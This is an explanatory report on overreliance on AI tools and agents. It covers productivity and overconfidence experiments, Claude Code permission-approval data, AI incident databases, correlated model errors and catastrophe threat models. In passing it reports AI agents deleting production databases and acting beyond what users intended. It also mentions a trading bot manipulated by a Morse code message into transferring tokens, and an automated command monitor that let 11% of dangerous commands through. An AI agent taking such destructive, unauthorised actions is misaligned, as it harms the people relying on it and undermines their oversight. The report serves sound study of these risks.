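Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, accepts that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, and he doesn't regard this as a failure. Closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive, he says, but a collapse would be worse. The comparison is a good one, though drivers usually get a warning before a bridge closes. Taking websites offline, as the FBI advised, was more like a planned bridge closure than the NSA's outage was, because the owners chose the moment and could tell their users.

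Others think companies are fixing flaws badly. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the outages "a failure of implementation". In his view, the AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Approving a patch this way would be a clear example of overreliance. The risk is believable, but neither Shah nor Forlini shows that this happened at the NSA or JPMorgan. Forlini asks whether the AI tools exaggerated the danger or recommended too many changes at once, but does not answer.

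Prince Kohli, who heads a software testing company, told Deutscher that companies often deploy fixes without fully understanding the effects on connected systems. Kohli's firm would benefit if companies tested more. Nikesh Arora, who blames "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, runs Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Both could still be right, and they probably see more of this work than most people, but they are giving general impressions, not the results of an investigation.

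Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in would cost a company $50 million and an outage $5 million. A week of testing would cut the chance that the patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%, saving $200,000 on average. If the flaw is on a public website with a one in 1,000 chance of a break-in each day it stays unpatched, waiting a week costs about $350,000 on average, so the company should patch at once. If the flaw is on an internal system, where the daily chance is one in 10,000, waiting costs only about $35,000, so the company should test first.

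It is therefore a mistake to treat every flaw the same way, whether by patching at top speed or by testing for a week. An organisation with 1,400 flaws to fix needs skilled staff to spend time working out which are on systems that outsiders can reach. It can also take an exposed system offline while it tests the patch, or install the patch on a few machines first. But air traffic control can't close for a week, and a test on a few machines may miss a fault that appears only under full load, as Microsoft's defect did.

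Hurrying is not always careless. An administrator who skips a test because attackers are already using a flaw has weighed the evidence and may well be right, even if the patch then causes an outage. It is careless to install a patch on an important system without asking whether it could wait, or without a way to undo it. Public information about the NSA and JPMorgan does not show which of these happened.

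Steinhauer expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. This is plausible for any one piece of software, because it contains a limited number of flaws. But better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, and hurried fixes can add new ones. The PHP flaws survived for years in code that many people could read, so a great many more may remain. Collins worries that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while companies still test and deploy fixes at human speed. If he is right, more staff will help for a while, but companies will eventually need to make testing faster too.

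## Experiments on why users trust AI too much

Grigorev approved a command he could have examined more closely, and Leslie filed citations she had not looked up. Cases like these show that misplaced trust can do great damage, but not how common it is, because few people publish accounts of an agent working well. Experiments give a fairer picture. Researchers ask people how much an AI tool helped them, or how well they did with it, and compare the answers with recorded times or a marking key.

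### METR's trials of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that researchers at METR ran with 16 experienced programmers in the first half of 2025. The programmers supplied 246 real jobs, such as bug fixes, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, most chose the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

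The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The measurement is imprecise because the trial had only 16 people. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been very small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had made.

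The developers' predictions for individual jobs matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged specifically what AI contributed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easy may also feel quick, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear. Another possible reason is that people judge a tool by how often it gives them something usable. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which programmers' sense of their own productivity tracked the share of AI suggestions they accepted more closely than it tracked any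 other measure the researchers chose.

The trial doesn't show that programmers trust AI blindly, though it is often cited as proof. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to the code they kept, and the finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. They checked the output well enough but misjudged whether using AI saved them time. They were poorly calibrated but did not over-rely on AI, and the result was slower work rather than lost data.

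Other trials have found that AI speeds programmers up. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. Those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the interval was again wide. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial of 4,867 developers at several companies that found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR's participants were that kind of developer, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

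METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

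A participant in the first trial had described the same problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

That warning was right about the slowdown. Today's agents are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 19% figure is not a good estimate of the effect of current tools. It is less clear whether people now judge the benefit accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had no measurements to compare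 these reports with, but it examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### How people rate work they did with AI

Wrongly believing that code is secure can do more harm than misjudging time, because the programmer may publish the code. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks and let only some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of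 such studies, adds that some ways of prompting the assistant led to safer code, so users' habits mattered as well as the tool.

The finding about security is now mostly out of date, since the assistants of 2022 were much weaker than today's. The finding about confidence may last longer, because better models do not necessarily make people better judges, and may even make judging harder. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve programmers' productivity but harm their understanding. Someone who doesn't understand a program will have trouble judging whether it is safe.

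Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested confidence more directly. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average the participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group that had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got about 17 right. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 452 people, including a comparison group without AI, and found the same pattern, even though they paid participants extra for judging their scores accurately.

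People tend to rate themselves a little above average anyway, so AI did not cause all of the four-point error, but the way participants used ChatGPT probably contributed. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most of them rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often pasted in the problem and took the answer. Somebody who works through a logic problem by hand gets stuck on the hard ones and knows which answers were guesses, whereas ChatGPT answers hard and easy problems equally smoothly. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a similar explanation: instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check.

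Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people overestimate how much time AI saves them, even on trivial tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Their three experiments had 2,691 participants. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 7, which was not distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, those who used AI took 10 seconds longer, mainly because typing or pasting a prompt takes time. Like METR's programmers, participants predicted fairly accurately how long they would take on their own, but underestimated how long they would take with AI.

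Experience with AI made this worse. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to believe it was faster. These were small tasks within a single session, and losing ten seconds on them does no harm. But the result is worrying because users are often told to learn an agent's limits by trying it, and here using the tool did not teach people how much it helped.

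### Accepting wrong answers

Unlike the experiments above, Shaw and Nave's (2026) *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* shows what people do when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty advice. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted 93% of the chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, and were 11.7% more confident than people who worked without it. PsyPost reports that their accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong.

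Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is beyond it. A human adviser usually gives more clues that an answer may be unreliable.

People in the experiment accepted 80% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones. The problem is the small difference between these rates, which means that people could barely tell wrong answers from right ones. A high acceptance rate alone would be sensible with a reliable adviser. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and its user accepts answers at the rates in the experiment. The user will catch 2 of the 10 errors and reject about 6 of the 90 right answers, so a company that relies on this person to review the chatbot's work will get little benefit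 from the review.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, which found that AI advice also made people less willing to admit ignorance. Without AI, participants said they did not know the answer 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying them for good answers raised the figures only to 8% and 16%.

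For accuracy to fall that far, the advice must have been mostly wrong, and chatbots normally do better than that on everyday questions. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are also artificial, and nobody suffers if a volunteer gets one wrong. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often people make mistakes with AI at work. They are better evidence of how people respond when the AI is wrong, and Leslie's filings suggest that professional training and a serious case do not reliably change that response.

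### Whether knowing more about AI helps

In the experiment with the law school problems, participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said the team had expected the opposite. The Neuroscience News headline *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* is misleading. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overrate themselves most. Separately from the link with AI literacy, Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared, but did not reverse, when people used ChatGPT. Strong and weak performers misjudged themselves to a similar degree.

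That link may also have a simpler explanation. The literacy test was a questionnaire in which people rated their own knowledge and skills. People who rate their AI skills highly will probably also think highly of the work they do with AI, whether or not they know much about it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives some support for this. Students' ratings of their own abilities predicted neither how carefully they used a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did. A workshop on questioning the chatbot's answers improved how they used it but barely changed how they rated themselves.

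On this evidence, being in the habit of checking a model is more useful than understanding how it works. Shaw and Nave's findings on personal traits fit this idea. People who enjoy thinking hard rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, as did people who were good at solving unfamiliar problems, while people with more trust in technology accepted more.

Practice alone does not seem to be enough. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Bainbridge pointed out that plant operators learn from practice only if they get feedback. AI users who never time their work or look up the answer get no feedback. METR's employees had unusually clear feedback from their own employer's trial, and they reported the least benefit from AI. METR thinks the feedback probably made their estimates more accurate, but admits that they may have overcorrected.

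### How often people approve an agent's requests

Companies that make agents can see what users do outside the laboratory. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% by August 2026.

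Many users had stopped looking at the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. By June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

A 97% approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were safe. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which part of their behaviour it was studying. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but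 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six testers missed the command while still fresh. They may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Programmers guarding their own databases would probably do better, but they seem unlikely to catch nearly all such commands.

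Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to make human reviewers look bad. Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, agreed that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but noted that the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

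### Complacency or learned trust

Experienced users supervise agents less closely than beginners do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The longest one in a thousand stretches of unattended work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, though the typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

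Anthropic argues that this is mostly a change in how people supervise. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for beginners, which fits the idea that experienced users stop approving every step and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is sensible for a programmer to check an agent's work less often as it improves, as a manager would with a new employee.

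The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer supervision than it appears. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if nobody were watching more carefully. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither necessarily means that the user had spotted a danger. The figures for experienced users may also leave out people who quit after a serious failure, such as a deleted database, because people reach 750 sessions only if the agent has served them well.

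One way to tell learned trust from complacency is to see whether people still pay attention when it matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual requests. They evidently read the plans, perhaps because a plan comes once and is written for a person. That looks like a reasonable way to divide their effort. The testers who approved a plainly dangerous command are harder to excuse, because an agent's good record justifies looking less often but not approving a harmful command that is on the screen.

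Most users probably have some of both. Grigorev was attentive enough to stop his agent when it began building duplicates, but later the same evening he let it run the command that deleted his database.

### What 500 flawless runs can prove

Learned trust is based on a track record, and people easily overestimate how much they can conclude from a clean one. Suppose an agent has done 500 jobs without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each job, independently of the others, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^500. For *p* = 0.6%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.6% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, here 3/500, gives a quick estimate of this bound.

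An agent that fails 0.6% of the time has the same 5% chance of getting through the next 500 jobs without a failure, so it has a 95% chance of failing at least once. What its owner has seen so far doesn't rule out that failure rate with the usual degree of confidence.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, but ordinary failure rates also produce clean records. Suppose 1,000 people each give 500 jobs to an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 jobs. About 600 of them will see no failures and conclude that it never fails, and about 240 of those will see at least one failure in the next 500 jobs. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should, after 500 clean runs, put the chance of a failure in the next 500 at one half. The owner would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

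Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the next jobs resemble the earlier ones, which was not true when Summer Yue moved from a test inbox to her real one. It also assumes the owner would have noticed any failure. A lawyer who has used AI for 50 briefs without a complaint may have filed several false citations that nobody checked.

### When people trust AI too little

Some users underrate AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, with people recruited through a freelancing site. They finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the tool but thought they had been only about 35% faster. This is the reverse of METR's result. The task suited the tool well, and the participants didn't have years of experience with the code, which would have made them faster without it.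 People seem to rely on a rough general estimate of how much AI helps, which is too high for some tasks and too low for others.

Anthropic also thinks that agents can handle more freedom than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest unattended runs in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures measure different things, because the first is how long the agent runs and the second is how long a person would need. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes only half the time, and few people would leave an agent with that success rate alone with a live system. Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more, but it is probably right that some users are too cautious. Those users lose time, and lists of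 incidents don't record that loss.

Whether 500 clean runs are enough depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose checking each job takes a minute and catches every failure. If an agent sorts holiday photographs and a mistake takes an hour to fix, then even at a failure rate of 0.6%, fixing mistakes takes an average of 22 seconds per job, and the owner should stop checking. If a mistake would take 1,000 hours to fix, the average at the same failure rate is six hours per job, and spending a minute to read the command is worthwhile.

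## How common these failures are and how large they could become

The owner of an AI agent can count both its failures and the jobs it has done. Several organisations count failures across AI use as a whole, but nobody knows the total number of jobs, so it is much easier to learn what kinds of failure happen than how often they happen. It is even harder to estimate how large a failure could be, because the largest accidents are rare and the worst may not have happened yet.

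### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public list built from news reports that people submit and editors review. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022.

These totals partly reflect what the editors had time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Atherton, one of the editors, had searched the local press there for earlier cases. The batch also included the February incident with Summer Yue's inbox. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

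Many of the entries do not involve carelessness. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of the database's incidents as intentional. Atherton put eleven of the new entries in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and at least six of those involve someone acting in bad faith. In one, a user reportedly used a Morse code message to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

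Another 19 entries concern false citations and similar errors in formal records, most of which are careless. Charlotin's specialist list of court decisions was growing by about 400 cases a quarter at the time, so the database added roughly one such entry for every twenty on that list. The list itself leaves out errors that no court noticed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts a broader range of events. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor had about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026, many of which describe no accident. For example, the launch of a Meta agent counts as a hazard because people worried about its access to their data. A television interview in which Anthropic's chief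 executive warned about future AI also counts as a hazard.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two databases with a third, screened out hazards and combined duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of the incidents that the researchers could match to company filings, the companies that provided or used the AI had themselves reported fewer than 2%. The public knows about PocketOS because Crane wrote a post, and about Amazon's outages because employees talked to a newspaper. If a company deletes a database, restores a backup and tells nobody, the incident appears in none of these counts.

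### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harm people report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a raw count can mislead when all three are changing.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Americans talking to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the danger had grown sixfold, although each conversation had probably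 become safer. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers give their classification only a 59% chance of being right.

The same may be true of AI incidents in general. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, from 300 million to about 850 million, while the database's yearly total rose by 55%, so incidents per user may well have fallen. But users were giving AI more dangerous jobs, and one agent with access to a production system can do more damage than thousands of people asking a chatbot for recipes. A good denominator for the rate of careless misuse would be the number of times an agent acted on a live system or a person relied on an answer that mattered.

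The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor substitute for a rate per use, because the amount of AI news also depends on product launches and share prices.

Companies hold better data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends near-miss logs, which record failures caught before they took effect. Aviation has a confidential system for collecting such reports. For AI, European and Californian law requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these duties are narrow and do not require publication. They would often not cover the deletion of a customer database.

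### Surveys of outages blamed on AI code

Surveys ask companies directly, so they don't depend on news reports. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a survey in which 81% of respondents said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026, all of them working on complex and critical software.

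Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* gives a similar figure, based on a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and managers by the polling company Censuswide. A quarter said that AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) advertises "78% more incidents", but according to the text underneath, 78% of respondents reported an increase, which could be as small as one incident each. Qodo sells AI tools for reviewing code, and New Relic sells monitoring software.

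In a broader survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported any AI incident in 2025, the same as in 2024. The survey covered many industries and used the OECD's definition, under which an incident has to harm people, property, rights or critical infrastructure. Undo and Qodo asked people who run software about any failure in production. The gap between 8% and 89% comes mostly from differences in what counted and who answered, though some of it may be real growth between 2025 and 2026.

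We would also expect high figures if AI code were no worse than human code. Suppose a company has ten production incidents in six months, and AI helped with a fifth of its changes. If AI-assisted changes fail exactly as often as others, the chance that at least one of the ten incidents involves AI is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, which matches Qodo's figure. To show that AI had made matters worse, researchers would have to ask how many incidents there were in total and how many changes AI had helped to make.

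Qodo's figures are weak evidence for its claim that automated checks on AI code prevent outages. Qodo notes that companies with more than 10,000 employees had the highest outage rate, 40%, and that only 68% of them had such checks, compared with 79% overall. But companies that large run more systems, so they have more chances of at least one outage. Qodo contrasts them with companies of 2,501 to 5,000 employees, 84% of which had checks, but 27% of these had still suffered an outage, slightly more than the average.

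The surveys are more informative about habits. Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. If that is even roughly right, these companies routinely deploy code they don't fully understand, and most of the time it evidently does no great harm.

### What Google's DORA research found

The best evidence on whether AI makes software less reliable comes from an annual survey of software teams by DORA, a research group at Google. The 2024 survey had about 3,000 respondents. Each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% decrease in the stability of software releases and a 1.5% decrease in the amount of work delivered, according to TechTarget. The stability score is based on respondents' answers about how often releases go wrong, so a 7.2% decrease does not mean 7.2% more outages.

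In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, software teams that used AI more also delivered more, a reversal of the earlier relationship. Of those surveyed, 90% used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day, according to RedMonk (2025). Google Cloud reports that greater AI use was still linked to lower stability, and RedMonk observes that it went with better results on nearly every other measure. DORA's estimates compare people with similar traits, working environments and processes.

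These correlations are based on self-reports, and hurried teams might both use more AI and break more software. Still, Google sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible than the vendors' surveys. We would also expect more output and lower stability if people release changes faster than they can test them. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by reviewing its testing and its ability to undo changes (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026).

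DORA argues that AI amplifies whatever a team already does, so good engineering offers some protection. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes this, using records of work instead of opinions. In its data from 22,000 developers, the median time a change spends in review has risen by 441%, and Faros describes the signs of declining quality as considerably worse than a year earlier. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and its customers may not be typical.

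No public source compares outage rates before and after AI coding tools and isolates AI's effect. The closest evidence is CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build-and-test runs on its service. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that the success rate had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. But this rate doesn't measure outages, because a failed build stops faulty code before customers see it. More failed builds could mean that AI produces worse code, that the tests catch more, or both.

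This evidence suggests that small failures involving AI are now an ordinary part of running software, and that AI has probably made releases somewhat less stable. It doesn't show how likely any one use is to go wrong. Frequent small failures also don't add up to a large one. It would take 46,000 incidents costing $10,000 each to equal what Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes.

### When many users make the same mistake at once

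Suppose 10,000 companies each have an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of deleting the company's database on any given day. If the failures are independent, one company loses its database on an average day. If instead the agents share a fault that strikes all of them on the same day, once in 10,000 days, the average is still one deletion a day, but nothing happens for about 27 years and then all 10,000 companies lose their databases together. AWS staff needed a day to recover Grigorev's data, and they could not have done the same for 10,000 customers at once.

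In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in several countries. Unsafe default settings in a popular AI agent could similarly expose many users to the same failure at once.

AI models largely make the same mistakes, so using several of them is less safe than it would be if their mistakes differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper suggests that the models share training data and that companies refine them in similar ways. Some of the questions may have had answers in the training data, which would distort the figures.

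*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A lawyer who checks one chatbot's answer with another may therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

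*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on what one expects from independent models. Suppose two models take a test, and each answers 95% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half correctly. Even if the models share nothing else, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 70% of the questions. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect about 60%, and might mistake the difference for evidence of copying.

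This is a good reason to be careful about why the models agree, but the cause matters less to a user who wants a second model as a backup. If both models fail on the hard questions, the second gives little protection where the user needs it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that decisions can get worse when decision-makers share a system, even if it is the most accurate one available and nothing malfunctions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits them with the first formal account of the problem. The 2021 paper's main example is hiring, and an invented case with small numbers shows how the problem arises.

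Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. An algorithm ranks that person first 60% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. Each firm also has its own human recruiter, who ranks that person first only 50% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on a single list. The outstanding applicant is among them 80% of the time.
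- If both use their own recruiters, the first firm finds the outstanding applicant 50% of the time. When it misses, the second firm's recruiter gets an independent look at the remaining two and picks the right one 62.5% of the time. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81.25%.

The less accurate recruiters do slightly better together because the second can correct the first one's mistake. Yet each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps a recruiter, switching raises a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant from about 41% to 47.5%. If its rival has already switched, the chance rises from 37.5% to 40%. Both firms therefore switch, and each one's chance falls from about 41% to 40%. Neither firm is careless, since each checks which tool is more accurate and chooses sensibly, but the loss appears only when the firms are considered together.

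### What financial regulators worry about

Financial regulators have thought about shared systems for longer than most, because one bank's failure can bring down others. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, published a report on AI that listed dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among its main concerns. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar points in April 2025. If many banks use models with the same weakness, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too much as a result. Trading systems built on similar models could buy the same assets and then all sell in a crisis, with each sale pushing prices down and triggering more sales.

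A shared lending mistake could start such a sell-off, which would be a cascading failure. Knight's loss was easier to contain because only one firm was sending bad orders and other firms were willing to trade against it.

A survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, found that three-quarters of the firms surveyed were already using AI. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named. These shares give only a rough idea of how concentrated the suppliers are, because the market has changed a great deal since then and the shares don't measure how much each firm depends on a supplier. The regulators warned about what could happen, but did not report that it had happened.

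### Could careless misuse cause a catastrophe?

*TASRA* (2023), by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, sorts the ways AI could harm society as a whole according to who would be responsible. Three of its six types of harm require no bad intentions. In one, so many people contribute to the harm that nobody is clearly accountable. In another, a system has a far bigger impact than its makers expected, as when a research prototype leaks. In the third, the makers expect a large impact, but it turns out worse than they had hoped. In one of the paper's stories, a tool that helps governments negotiate is trained to keep users engaged, so it keeps reviving old disputes, and relations between countries deteriorate.

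The argument depends on three premises: developers often cannot predict how widely people will use a system or what for, a system can spread through society before anyone recognises the harm, and the harm can be so severe or hard to reverse that noticing it later is not enough to repair it.

The events of 2026 strongly support the first premise. Nobody planned for OpenClaw to spread as fast as it did, or for Anthropic's tests to reach real companies. Responsibility was also as diffuse as Critch and Russell feared, most obviously after the PocketOS deletion. The events support the second premise less, because users noticed most of these failures within minutes or days, although Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. They support the third least, since nearly everyone recovered. The taxonomy lists possibilities without giving their probabilities, so a year without a disaster does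 not refute it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect less dramatic outcomes. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They expect familiar methods, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, to contain accidents, though not to prevent them all. They also expect resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, to help.

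This also depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is mixed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with more. People often followed this order in 2026, but it protected them less than the argument assumes, as Yue found when she moved from her test inbox to her real one. Adoption wasn't always slow, either. Many Claude Code users let commands run without approval, and the US military used Maven in a war.

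**Those who deploy AI have good reasons to prevent accidents.** Accidents are bad for business. After their own accidents, Railway added its deletion delay within days and Amazon tightened its reviews. But the incentive is weaker when other people suffer the harm, as Payne and the families in Minab did.

Ordinary safety methods work on AI, and nearly every case here supports this. The mistake was to assume that people would use these methods, since even professional security testers did not always do so.

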